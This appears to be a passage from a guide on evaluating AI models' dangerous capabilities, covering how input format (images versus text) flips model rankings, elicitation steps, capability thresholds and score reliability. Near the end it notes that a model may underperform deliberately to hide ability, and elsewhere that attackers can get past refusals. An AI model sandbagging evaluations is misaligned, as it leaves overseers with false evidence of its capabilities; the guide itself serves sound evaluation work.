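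Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which judge prompt was most accurate. A tester can find this out by having experts grade the responses on which the prompts disagree, plus a sample of the rest. The tester can then choose the prompt that best matches the experts' grades and commit to it before scoring the model under review.

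## Find the cause of a reversal

In the invented chess example, Model A scored 82 on strings but only 61 on pictures. The tester has to run extra tests to find out whether the model misreads the boards or fails to find the checkmates.

### Separate reading from solving

A tester could look for the cause in four steps:

1. **Ask for a transcription.** Show the model each picture and ask only for the position as a FEN string. Software can check the result.
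2. **Return the model's own transcription.** In a new conversation without the picture, give the model the string it wrote and ask for the checkmate.
3. **Supply a correct transcription.** Ask again with the correct string, once without the picture and once with it.
4. **Change one visual feature at a time.** Redraw the boards with larger pieces, for example, and leave everything else alone.

The tester then looks for the step that restores the score. Here are three invented models that all score 61 on pictures.

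| What the model receives | Misreads the board | Reads the board but doesn't use what it read | Can't find the mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Its own transcription | 63 | 80 | 60 |
| A correct string | 82 | 82 | 62 |

Model A scores 82 on strings, so it can't be like the model in the last column. Its transcriptions show which of the other two it resembles, though a real model will often be a mixture. If a correct string helps only when the tester removes the picture, the picture is interfering.

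The model should transcribe the image and solve the problem in separate calls. Sun and colleagues compared this with doing both in one call, using school maths problems. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% on text and 30.7% on images of the text. It scored 94.8% when it transcribed the images in one call and solved the problems in another, but only 18.0% when it did both in one call. So it could read the images, and most of its failures came after that step. Further training that left the image-processing part of the model unchanged raised its image score to 92.7%, which supports the same conclusion.

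But the procedure can also create errors. GPT-5.2 scored 96.5% when it worked directly from the images and 68.2% with separate calls. A low score on a model's own transcriptions therefore doesn't prove that the model misreads images when it solves problems directly.

A correct transcription can be misleading too, if the model produced it from memory. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that five models averaged about 30% accuracy when counting the pieces on Western chess starting boards with one piece removed or replaced. A model that has memorized the usual starting position could transcribe an ordinary board perfectly while making little use of the image, so a tester should include positions that differ slightly from familiar ones.

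If a model fails in both formats, it is more likely to be struggling to solve the task than to read it, but it may also be misreading both formats. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), two sizes of Qwen3-VL did worse than random legal moves, whether given board images or FEN. A simple reading test, such as *ChessQA*'s task of listing the pieces in a FEN string, would help distinguish these causes.

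### When there is no exact transcription

A photograph has no equivalent of a FEN string, but a tester can still check whether the model recognises what matters in it. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, did this with factual questions about photographs of animals, plants, celebrities and landmarks, among other things. For a photograph of a moth, the steps were roughly these:

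1. Ask whether it is a pale tussock moth, then ask the same about three wrong species. The model passes only if it gets all four right.
2. Ask the original question, such as where this insect comes from.
3. If the answer is wrong, ask where the pale tussock moth comes from.

A model that passes the first step, fails the second and passes the third knows the fact but doesn't retrieve it from the picture. This happened in 13% to 21% of cases across four small open models and two sets of questions. In 6% to 26% of cases, the model didn't recognise the subject. In the largest group, 37% to 64% of cases, the model recognised the subject but still answered wrongly after being told its name.

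Vo and colleagues warn that these labels describe test results and don't prove causes. A model might recognise a moth well enough to reject three random alternatives but not well enough to tell it from a close relative. For the photographs of failed experiments, a tester should choose wrong answers that a competent scientist might seriously consider.

### Change one visual feature

Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, tested reading almost by itself. Three models had to copy out grids of 15 by 15 cells, each filled or empty. Every grid was an image, but the drawing style varied:

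- **Text characters:** a # for each filled cell and a full stop for each empty one.
- **Plain squares:** black or white squares without gridlines.
- **Square characters:** black and white square symbols from a standard character set.
- **Squares with digits:** plain squares with a small 1 in each black cell and a 0 in each white one.

The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if the model finds most of the filled cells and marks few empty ones as filled. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, since a model that labeled every cell empty would be 89% accurate on the sparsest grid.

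| | Text characters, 15 grids | Plain squares, 15 grids | Square characters, 3 grids | Squares with digits, 3 grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 | 76.6 | 85.7 |

All three models copied text characters much better than plain squares. The required answer was the same length in both cases, so the difficulty of writing out 225 symbols doesn't explain the gap. Adding gridlines raised Claude's score on squares only slightly, from 29.6 to 32.6.

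ChatGPT led Gemini by 21 points on text characters and trailed it by 35 on squares with digits. The two comparisons cover different numbers of grids, so the way the grids were drawn may not explain the whole swing. On the three grids common to both, ChatGPT scored roughly 81 with text characters. Gemini scored somewhere between about 48 and 75, because the paper gives two figures for the densest of those grids, about 63 in a table and at most 46 in the text. The order still reverses, but ChatGPT's lead with text characters may have been as small as 6 points.

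Levental ran each condition once and reported the better of two Gemini runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are unreliable. The drop for ChatGPT is large enough to take seriously, though it needs to be replicated. Compared with plain squares, the digits helped all three models, but they helped ChatGPT much less than the other two.

The ranking on plain squares also depended on how full the grid was. On the five sparsest grids, Gemini averaged 68, ChatGPT 44 and Claude 30. On fuller grids, Gemini fell to between 5 and 20 and wrote the same L-shapes whatever the picture contained. A tester who varies the drawing style should therefore keep the fullness of the grid fixed, then vary fullness separately.

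### Draw the scene in text characters

Another way to find a reading failure is to replace the image with a drawing made of text characters, which the model receives as ordinary text. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for four of its 17 multi-step tasks: getting through a maze, sliding blocks into place, fitting pieces together and correcting an equation made of matchsticks.

GPT-5 did better with text than with images on most of the tasks, and its success rate was often three to four times as high. This suggests that reading the images was its main problem. With text, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one task, got worse on another and showed no significant change on two. Two open models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V, struggled in both formats.

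Effects this uneven could easily reverse a ranking. A text drawing removes the need to see the maze, but its rows and columns of characters could also make the route easier to plan. GPT-5's improvement is therefore good evidence of a reading problem, but probably not an exact measure of its size.

On the matchstick task, by contrast, all four models did substantially better with images. This is probably because the text version built each large digit out of smaller characters, whose irregular shapes and spacing distorted it. Asking the models to transcribe the equation would test this explanation. Without such a check, a tester might conclude that the models reason better about pictures, when the text version was just hard to read.

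VisGym also includes a direct test of perception. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the starting and finished states of a puzzle, which were different, and had to say whether they looked exactly the same. It wrongly said yes for 57% of the matchstick pairs and 80% of the pairs from a puzzle about ordering zoomed-in views. For three other puzzles, the figures were 18%, 2% and 0%. This test is easy to run and needs no transcription, and it shows that a model's perception can be adequate for one task and poor for another.

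### Look for reading failures in text too

Tang and colleagues trace many of the errors models made on SEAM to two causes, one in each format. In images, models reported features that weren't there. For example, when Gemma-3-12B had to count the routes between two points in a network, it correctly counted two from the text version, but four from the drawing after adding three nonexistent lines. Such errors were particularly common where lines crossed near the edge of one of the patches that the model divides an image into.

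The problem with text was that models break notation into tokens that don't match its meaning. One molecule's string contains 11 carbon atoms, each written as "c", but Qwen2.5-VL-72B received them in only six tokens, such as "ccc" and ")c". It counted 7 carbons from the string and all 11 from the drawing.

Chess strings have the same problem. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) shows that a related model's tokenizer turns "PPP", three white pawns in a row, into a single token. The string for the rook endgame also contains "PPP".

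Broken-up notation is a plausible cause of errors, but Tang and colleagues' test didn't confirm it. When they reran the chess questions with each piece as a separate token, Qwen's accuracy barely changed, going from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the clearer tokens helped but their unfamiliarity hurt, and the two effects cancelled out. That may be true, but testing it would require training a model on the separated notation. The carbon example shows how such an error could happen, but we don't yet know how much of the gap between formats it explains.

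### Does perception explain everything?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that weak perception accounts for most of what looks like weak reasoning on visual puzzles. They studied puzzles in which a model works out a rule from a few pictures and applies it to a new one. They had a model describe each picture separately, so that no description could give away the rule, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added.

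The descriptions raised scores by 11 to 13 points on three sets of puzzles. Descriptions from a stronger model helped much more. On a set called ACRE, the older model LLaVA-1.5 scored 22.0% alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. The researchers attributed about 80% of failures to perception, based on the models' written reasoning.

The ACRE result is strong evidence that LLaVA's main problem there was reading the pictures. The 80% figure is weaker evidence, because the researchers assigned each failure to the earliest mistake. If a model misread a picture and would also have missed the rule, they counted only a reading failure. On another set, Mini-ARC, GPT-4o's own descriptions raised its score only from 8% to 20%. About a third of the failures the researchers examined at that stage were reasoning errors.

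A newer test shows more clearly that correct reading isn't always enough. In *CREATE*, Yang, Jangra and Muresan (2026) gave 11 models puzzles made of three photographs. One puzzle shows a grasshopper, a sidecar and a screwdriver, and the answer is "cocktail" because each is the name of one. On the 80 puzzles that people also attempted, every model scored 30 to 66 points higher when given the three words instead of the photographs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, went from 32.5% to 90.0%.

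This failure seems to involve more than misreading the words. In one version of the test, the models had to name the words before solving the puzzle. In the 146 responses that named all three correctly, the models solved the puzzle only 26% of the time, compared with 53% when they received the same words as text.

Perception doesn't explain everything, because those two figures would then be about equal. Instead, about half of the models' success disappeared even though they had written down the right words. With the words typed out, 47% of the attempts still failed, which neither misreading nor the presence of the photographs can explain.

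Yang and colleagues conclude that the images interfere with linking the words. This is plausible, since 22.8% of the models' wrong answers described what the photographs literally showed, compared with 8.9% of people's. But only the condition with photographs required the model to name the words and find the link in one response, which is another possible explanation. A tester could separate the two explanations by typing the correct words and leaving the photographs in place, as in the third step of the chess procedure.

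Reading and solving also overlap in these puzzles. A photograph of a screwdriver could stand for "tool", and the right word depends on the other two pictures. Claude Opus 5.5 named a photograph correctly 21.3% of the time without help and 88.3% of the time when given the words for the other two. Part of that rise may come from Yang and colleagues' use of exact matching, which counted a name as wrong if it added detail. Opus often did this, for example by answering "bamboo steamer" for "steamer". It ranked last of the 11 models on exact matching but first on the share of the intended words that its labels contained. Reading tests therefore need to be scored as carefully as any other test.

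CREATE also has an apparent reversal with a different cause. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the small open model Gemma-4-12B on typed words, by 73.8% to 56.3%, but scored only 7.5% on photographs, against Gemma's 12.5%. When the instructions explained that each picture stood for a word with a second meaning, Sol scored 23.8% on photographs and Gemma 5.0%. The original deficit was only 6 solved puzzles against 10, so it could be chance, but the original instructions may also have been too unclear for Sol. Clearer instructions are worth trying before a more elaborate diagnosis.

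### What the cause means for a threshold

Suppose a policy requires safeguards for any model that can find 75 of the 100 checkmates. The three invented models all score 61 on pictures, but that score means something different for each.

The model that misreads boards scores 82 when given a correct string, which a user could type out or get from software, so its picture score doesn't show that it is below the threshold. The model that reads the board but doesn't use what it read needs even less help. Its score rises to 80 if the user asks it for a transcription and pastes that into a new conversation, which takes no chess knowledge.

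The model that can't find the mate scores 62 even with a correct string, so improving its vision wouldn't help. Its low score is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability, but not proof, because more computation or better instructions might still improve its reasoning. In CREATE, for example, explaining the task raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on photographs from 32.5% to 52.5%.

Some reading failures are harder to fix. If a model can't read a photograph of a failed experiment, a novice may be unable to describe the photograph well enough to help, but a team of specialists probably could. The failure therefore matters much less for a threshold about specialists.

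Even a real limit may not last. If a model already solves the problems when given correct descriptions, better vision alone may be enough for its next version to cross the threshold, as LLaVA's jump on ACRE illustrates. A developer who relies on a low picture score should therefore also report the score with correct descriptions, and test again whenever the model's vision improves.

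## Elicit the best performance in each format

A tester who knows why a model fails in one format still has to find out how much better it could do with help. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such help, called elicitation, improved models about as much as using 5 to 20 times more training computation would have.

The procedure below starts with several formats, so the result doesn't depend on one that happens to suit the model. Later steps generally require more resources.

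| Step | Main cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Try several formats on development items | One run of the development items per format | A score near chance in one format and well above it in another |
| 2. Let the model convert the input | At least one extra call per question | A lower score than with the original input |
| 3. Allow the tools a real user would have | Building and securing the harness | Tool errors, or a tool that does the tested work by itself |
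| 4. Vary the reasoning budget | Computing time | Answers that stop at the length limit, or scores that fall as the budget grows |
| 5. Consider further training | Training data, computing power and permission to train the model | Gains only on questions like the training ones |
| 6. Fix the choice and test on fresh items | Questions that nobody has used yet | A final score far below the development score |

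If a model clearly crosses the threshold at an early step, the tester can skip to the last step. In a rule-out test, which treats a low score as evidence that a model is below a threshold, the tester needs to complete every step or state a reason for skipping one.

### Try several formats on development items

Development items are questions that a tester uses to choose the settings and then leaves out of the final score. For the chess test, the tester might set aside 100 positions. Three ways to present a position (string, description or picture) and two ways to answer (four options or a free answer) make six combinations, which require 600 calls. Running everything three times, to see how much scores vary by chance, takes 1,800 calls.

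The Frontier Model Forum also recommends asking each question in several wordings, to check that a result doesn't depend on one of them. Testers can also vary the language. According to the Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages.

Even a small change of format can hide an ability. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 22 open models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, the same multiple-choice questions in two formats. In the lettered version, the prompt included the options, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters. In the completion version, the prompt included only the question, and they compared the probabilities of the full answers, corrected for length. The table gives average scores on four of the benchmarks.

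| Benchmark | Letters (%) | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU (exam material) | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3 | 78.0 |

A tester who used only the letter format would have concluded that most of these models couldn't do HellaSwag. The base version of Mistral Small scored 25.2%, which is about chance. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its score to 81.4%, so the model had evidently failed to follow the answer format. Worked examples take little effort to add and are worth trying whenever a score is close to chance.

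### Choose a format for each question

Lee and colleagues also proposed choosing between letters and completion separately for each question, according to which one the model "prefers". They find the preferences on training questions:

1. Give the model the question in both formats.
2. If it is wrong in both, discard the question.
3. If it is right in only one, label the question with that format, provided the model also gave the correct answer a higher probability there. Otherwise, discard it.
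4. If it is right in both, compare its margins, meaning the gap between its most likely and second most likely options. Choose the format with the wider margin if the two margins differ by at least 0.2. Otherwise, discard the question.
5. Train a small classifier on the labels, and let it choose the format for new questions.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in both formats. With letters, it gives its top two options probabilities of 70% and 20%, a margin of 0.5. With completion, the top two get 45% and 40%, a margin of 0.05. The margin is 0.45 larger with letters, so the label is "letters".

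This raised average scores by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande (working out what a sentence refers to) and 7.4 on PIQA, compared with using each model's better format for the whole benchmark. On five other benchmarks the average gain was less than one point, and on MMLU the method lowered scores by 1.2 points.

The three large gains may not be real. According to the paper, the classifier's inputs include "the index of the answer". If this is the index of the correct answer, the classifier could pick whichever format would lead to that answer.

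The scores fit that explanation well. Llama 3.2 1B scored 49.1% on PIQA with letters, which is no better than guessing between two options, and 76.7% with completion. Choosing between the formats somehow gave 88.4%. Now suppose that the model always picked the same letter and the classifier knew the answer. It could choose letters whenever that letter was correct, and completion the rest of the time:

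0.491 + 0.509 × 0.767 ≈ 88.1%

The same calculation for HellaSwag gives 72.1%, close to the reported 71.8%. This doesn't prove that the answer leaked, but someone should repeat the experiment without that input before testers rely on the method.

A second result doesn't have this problem. The researchers also labelled questions by hand, choosing completion where an option would continue the sentence naturally and letters where the options needed comparing. A classifier trained on those labels scored 17.0 points below the better single format on OpenBookQA and 7.9 points below it on MMLU. Testers should therefore compare formats on development items rather than trust their sense of which one looks natural. Choosing one format for each kind of task is enough, and it captures the large differences in the table above.

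### Let the model convert the input

The two-call transcription test used to find reading failures can also raise a model's score. But it lowered GPT-5.2's score, so the tester should keep the direct version as a baseline.

Testers can also give the model both formats at once. On NeuroCognition's hard spatial memory test, adding text feedback to the images raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989. But on the easy version, Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 0.630 with images alone to 0.256 with images and text. Each condition had only three runs, so the drop could be due to chance, but testers still can't assume that more input is better.

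A model may also need different formats for different parts of a task. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) studied ARC puzzles, which are unrelated to ARC-Challenge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A grid can be written in colours or numbers, and software can convert between the two without losing information.

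The researchers separated finding the rule from applying it, and varied the format of each part on 400 puzzles.

| | Text, in one step (%) | Rule found in text, applied in text (%) | Rule found in images, applied in text (%) | Rule found in images, applied in images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.25 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0 | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.25 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

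Finding the rule in images instead of text added 3.2 points on average. Applying it in images cost about 15. (The table works out at 14.25, and the difference seems to come from a Gemini score that is 2 points higher in the paper's text.)

Images might help models find a puzzle's rule. In one puzzle, the rule was to keep the large connected blocks of colour. GPT-4o identified this rule from the picture, but from the numbers its answer was to keep the most common number. But applying a rule requires getting every cell right, and the models confused neighbouring cells in large images.

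The evidence is stronger for o4-mini's 20.5-point loss, which is about six times its standard error, than for the gains from images, which are each only about one standard error. However, all three models improved with images, and because they answered the same puzzles, the comparison is more precise than the standard errors suggest.

Zhang and colleagues turned this into a method:

1. Show the example grids as images and ask for the rule in words.
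2. Give the model that rule and the grids as text, and ask for the answer.
3. Draw the answer as an image and ask the model whether it fits the examples. If it doesn't, return to the second step with that feedback, up to three times.

Across four models and three sets of puzzles, the method raised scores by an average of 4.3 points over text alone. Extra attempts don't seem to explain the whole gain. When three models checked their answers over three rounds, they gained 0.5 to 1 point checking them as text and 1.5 to 3.75 points checking them as images.

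The four models ranked in the same order on the 400 puzzles with and without the method, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 35.0% on text alone to 42.25% with the method. That would have moved it from below a 40% cut-off to above it. These models are now well over a year old, so current models may gain by different amounts.

### Allow realistic tools

The right tools for a test depend on which user the threshold claim describes. For cyber tests, the Frontier Model Forum recommends stating the tools, skills and resources that each kind of attacker would have, from novices to well-resourced hacking groups. The AI Security Institute adds that attackers differ in how well they write prompts and judge answers, and in how much computation they can afford.

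In the chess test, software that turns a picture into a FEN string seems a fair tool, since any user could get it. A chess engine would find the mate by itself, so allowing one would defeat the purpose of testing the model's own chess ability. If the claim is about what a person can achieve with the model, the engine is allowed, but the comparison group without the model should have it too.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model could fail a test with today's tools and pass it with better ones later, and suggests leaving a margin for this or putting an expiry date on the result. An attacker could also combine two models with different strengths, which a test of either one alone would miss.

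Testing models that use tools over many steps raises further problems, such as measuring how reliably they behave from run to run. For these problems, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, refers testers to METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations* and other documents. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union.

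### Hints and notes help some models

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models hints about the kinds of pattern to look for in NeuroCognition's matrix puzzles. The average effect was not statistically significant in any format. The researchers suggest that the models struggle with the reasoning itself rather than with knowing which patterns to consider.

For the spatial memory and card-sorting tests, the researchers added automatic notes that restated the current situation and earlier moves at every turn. The notes came closest to a significant average effect on the hard picture version of card sorting, with a p-value of 0.052, meaning that an effect at least that large would occur about 5% of the time if the notes made no difference.

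An average can hide effects that matter for a particular model. On the hard text version of the spatial memory test, notes had no significant effect overall, but GLM-4.5V rose from 0.536 to 0.851 and o4-mini from 0.811 to 0.935. The four models that scored lower with notes had all scored at least 0.866 without them, so they had less to gain. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 0.866 to 0.826, moving from ahead of o4-mini to behind it. Three runs per model are too few to be confident of that reversal, but a tester assessing GLM-4.5V would still want to know how much it gained.

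### Vary the reasoning budget

More reasoning doesn't always help. When Haznitrama and colleagues switched it off for four models, scores on the text matrix puzzles with eight options rose significantly (p = 0.021). They suggest that long reasoning gives the wrong options more chances to mislead a model. Switching it off had no significant effect on free answers (p = 0.83) or picture puzzles (p = 0.173).

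This is modest evidence. With three comparisons, a standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.017. The researchers also changed the instructions, from asking for an explanation of the reasoning to asking for only the final answer, so the setting may not be the only cause.

A sensible minimum is to test each promising format with no reasoning, the default amount and the maximum. The tester should also count answers cut off by the length limit, because those questions must be rerun with a higher limit to measure ability.

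Another way to use computation is to collect several answers and keep the best. This is realistic only if the user could tell which one is best. Software can confirm a checkmate, so it is fair to allow ten attempts at a chess position. But a novice given ten explanations of a failed experiment may not know which to believe. If the tester uses the answer key to pick the best one, the score will exaggerate the help the novice would get.

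### Consider further training

The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions for these tests, possibly with extra training in the ability of concern. It reasons that even attackers with few resources can often get past refusals or do basic training themselves.

Zhang and colleagues show what training can add to performance. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 200,000 artificial ARC puzzles written as text. In a second version, they trained one model to find rules in images and another to apply them in text.

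| | 400 ARC puzzles (%) | BARC puzzles (%) | Re-ARC puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model before training | 3.25 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Text model after training | 9.75 | 37.0 | 7.0 |
| Image and text pair before training | 3.5 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| Image and text pair after training | 13.25 | 43.0 | 9.0 |

The pair gained more than the single model, but it had two models to train. Both setups gained far more on BARC, which comes from the same project as the training puzzles, than on the other two sets. So some of the improvement was specific to that kind of puzzle.

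Training on this scale may create an ability as well as reveal one. For a threshold, it matters more whether an attacker could do the same training. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, anyone with enough data and computing power could. If the developer will offer the model only through its own service and won't let users train it, a result from heavy training mainly shows what someone could do with stolen weights.

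### Fix the choice and test on fresh items

The International Network asks testers to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It warns that elicitation can mislead in both directions, by leaving abilities hidden or by fitting the method too closely to the development items. The AI Security Institute also has its researchers report what didn't work, so that others don't repeat it. For Model A, on 100 development positions, an invented record might look like this:

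| Version | Change | Reason | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picture, direct answer | Starting point | 61 |
| 2 | Transcribes the board, then solves it in a new call | Read the boards correctly but still missed mates | 80 |
| 3 | Larger reasoning budget | Some answers stopped at the limit | 84 |
| 4 | Hint to look for checks first | Overlooked some checks | 83 |

The tester stops changing version 3 and runs it once on 100 new positions, where it scores 81%. This is the score to compare with the threshold, because the highest of several development scores is usually partly due to luck. If the new score had been 65%, the tester would suspect that version 3 worked well only on the development positions. If the tester then changed the method again, they would need another set of new positions to test it.

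If the score is still low, the Frontier Model Forum recommends sorting the remaining failures into problems that are easy to fix, limits that some attackers could overcome, and real barriers. Only real barriers are good evidence that a model is below a threshold. A model may also underperform deliberately, and even good elicitation may not reveal its full ability then.

### Same format or best format?

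Giving every model the same format is fair when comparing models, but a tester checking a model against a threshold should use the realistic format in which that model performs best. As the International Network puts it, a prompt that doesn't suit a model "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately".

Scoring should stay the same either way. If "Re8#" counts as correct for one model, it has to count for all of them.

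It would also be misleading to compare Model A's 82 on strings with Model B's 70 on pictures and call A 12 points better at chess.

Testing two models in the same format can still favor one of them. On HellaSwag, when the models answered with letters, the version of Mistral Small trained to follow instructions scored 86.3%, 61 points more than the base version. In the completion format, the base version was slightly ahead, by 81.0% to 80.7%. The first comparison mostly measured whether the models could answer with a letter.

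A practical compromise is to give every model the same list of formats, development items, tools and number of attempts to improve the prompt, then use the format that worked best for each model. The report should also include the scores in the shared formats.

Thorough elicitation matters most when a developer argues that a new model is safe because it is weaker than an older one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the same prompting techniques for both models in such comparisons. But if the developer has spent months refining prompts for the older model, reusing them could make the new one look weaker than it is. The new model should therefore get its own round of elicitation.

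## Decide what the scores measure and where to draw the line

A threshold set on scores from one format tests how well a model does the task in that format. The result is good evidence of a more general ability only if scores differ much more between models than they do when the format changes, and among the leading models on SEAM they don't. A tester who has elicited the best performance in each format therefore still has to decide which scores the threshold applies to and what to do when the formats give conflicting results.

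### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where a "construct" is something nobody can observe directly, such as a personality trait. A dangerous capability is also a construct, because testers see only a model's answers and have to infer the capability from them.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) breaks construct validity into features that a tester can check. One is content validity, which requires the tasks to cover every important part of the ability. Others concern correlations between tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two maths benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. Models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other (convergent validity), and scores on the two should correlate more strongly with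 each other than with scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, the maths scores give no evidence of a distinct mathematical ability.

The same check works on formats. Suppose a tester scores many models on chess and chemistry, presenting each subject both as strings and as pictures. If the chess-picture scores correlate closely with the chess-string scores, the picture test is probably measuring chess. If they correlate more closely with the chemistry-picture scores, it is mostly measuring how well models read pictures.

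A test can leave out part of an ability, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls construct underrepresentation, or it can measure something unrelated, which is construct irrelevance. For example, a test that describes failed experiments in writing does not measure whether a model can read photographs of them. A chess test that rejects "Re8#" because it requires a different notation also measures whether the model uses that notation. Whether a skill is unrelated depends on the claim, since reading a physical board is part of the task for a robot that plays on one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore advises stating the intended interpretation of the scores and the decision they will inform before treating a gap in scores as a gap in capability.

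Philosophers of psychology disagree about what validity is. On one account, an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities, and the tester checks whether scores correlate as those relations predict. On another, the tester spells out the evidence and assumptions that link a score to a particular use. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) favours the first. The second looks more practical for threshold decisions, because the use is already fixed and nobody has mapped how an ability such as troubleshooting an experiment relates to a model's other abilities.

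### Split the variation in scores

Generalizability theory, a standard method in educational testing, shows how much of the variation in scores comes from the models and how much from the format. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + format effect + model-by-format interaction

The ten proprietary models that Tang and colleagues tested on SEAM average 62.2 across text and images. Claude Opus 4.1's average is 8.0 points above that, and the ten models' average text score is 8.3 points above it. If these two differences added, Opus 4.1 would score 78.5 on text. It scored 82.7, so its interaction is +4.2 points on text and -4.2 on images.

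With two formats, a tester can estimate the size of each part in four steps. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures the spread.

1. Average each model's text and image scores. The variance of these ten averages is 82.0.
2. Subtract each model's image score from its text score. The variance of the gaps is 30.2, and half of it, 15.1, is the variance due to the interaction.
3. Averaging two formats removes only half of the interaction, so the model variance is 82.0 − 15.1/2 = 74.4.
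4. The mean gap is 16.6 points. Half its square, less a small correction for the interaction, gives a format variance of 135.9.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 74.4 | 33% |
| Format | 135.9 | 60% |
| Model-by-format interaction, including chance | 15.1 | 7% |

The reliability of a ranking based on one format is

74.4 ÷ (74.4 + 15.1) ≈ 0.83

on a scale from 0 to 1. The format effect drops out because it raises or lowers every model equally. A fixed line is different. If a tester applied the same line to whichever format happened to be available, the format effect would count as error too, and the figure would be

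74.4 ÷ (74.4 + 135.9 + 15.1) ≈ 0.33

*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, calls these two properties relative generalizability and absolute dependability. The 0.33 is only illustrative, since two formats are too few to estimate how much formats vary in general. But the contrast is real, and also appears with milder changes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rankings stayed fairly stable when questions were paraphrased, while scores fell significantly.

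Reliability is much lower among the five models with the highest text scores. Their averages have a variance of only 5.8, and the interaction variance is 17.0. The third step gives 5.8 − 8.5 = −2.7, and since a variance can't be negative, the estimates of model variance and reliability are both zero. The five models' text and image scores therefore give no consistent order, though the models may still differ in capability. The estimate is also rough because it uses only five models. Choosing the top five by image score instead raises the reliability to 0.47.

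Adding more questions would barely improve the ten-model reliability. Chance in the choice of questions accounts for roughly 0.7 of the 15.1, so even unlimited questions would raise reliability only from 0.83 to 0.84. Averaging the two formats raises it to 0.91.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same thing on a larger scale for harnesses instead of formats, analysing 22 benchmarks on which AI models use tools to work through tasks. The benchmarks ranked complete systems (a model together with its harness) with a reliability of at least 0.935, but the reliability for the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

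Hardy and colleagues also point out that the same interaction can be signal or error. How well a model works with a particular harness is signal to someone who will deploy that pair, but error to someone who wants to rank the models themselves. The same applies to format. If users will send photographs, the tester wants to know about a model's particular weakness on photographs.

Some measurements depend even more on the instrument. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) reports that the reliability of a model's measured preferences was 0.051 with one instrument used once, and 0.348 with five instruments used five times each. Reliability estimates can also be very uncertain. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, and concluded that such a score shouldn't determine whether a model is deployed.

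### How a general factor fits with rank reversals

There is good evidence that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. Haznitrama and colleagues ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. It may seem odd that one general ability could explain so much when the order of the best models depends on whether they are given a string or a picture.

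SEAM's scores show how both can be true. Across the ten proprietary models, text and image scores have a correlation of 0.87, so a single factor would explain (1 + 0.87)/2, or about 93%, of the variance in the two sets of standardized scores. Among the top five models, the correlation is -0.20. Weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini raise the overall correlation, as they do Kendall's tau, because they score below the leaders in both formats.

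The ten benchmarks also seem to be mostly text, so they would be unlikely to reveal a factor specific to pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between scores on their picture version of the matrix puzzles and an average of standard benchmarks. This is weak evidence because it comes from a small set of models, but it is what we would expect if reading pictures were partly a separate ability.

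It is also unclear what the general factor is. Kearns analysed 19 reasoning tasks and found a dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. This factor correlated with parameter count, which suggested that it partly reflected model size. Kearns then fitted a model that treats size separately and rescales the scores to allow for floors and ceilings. This produced two factors of similar importance in place of the dominant one, explaining 41% and 36%.

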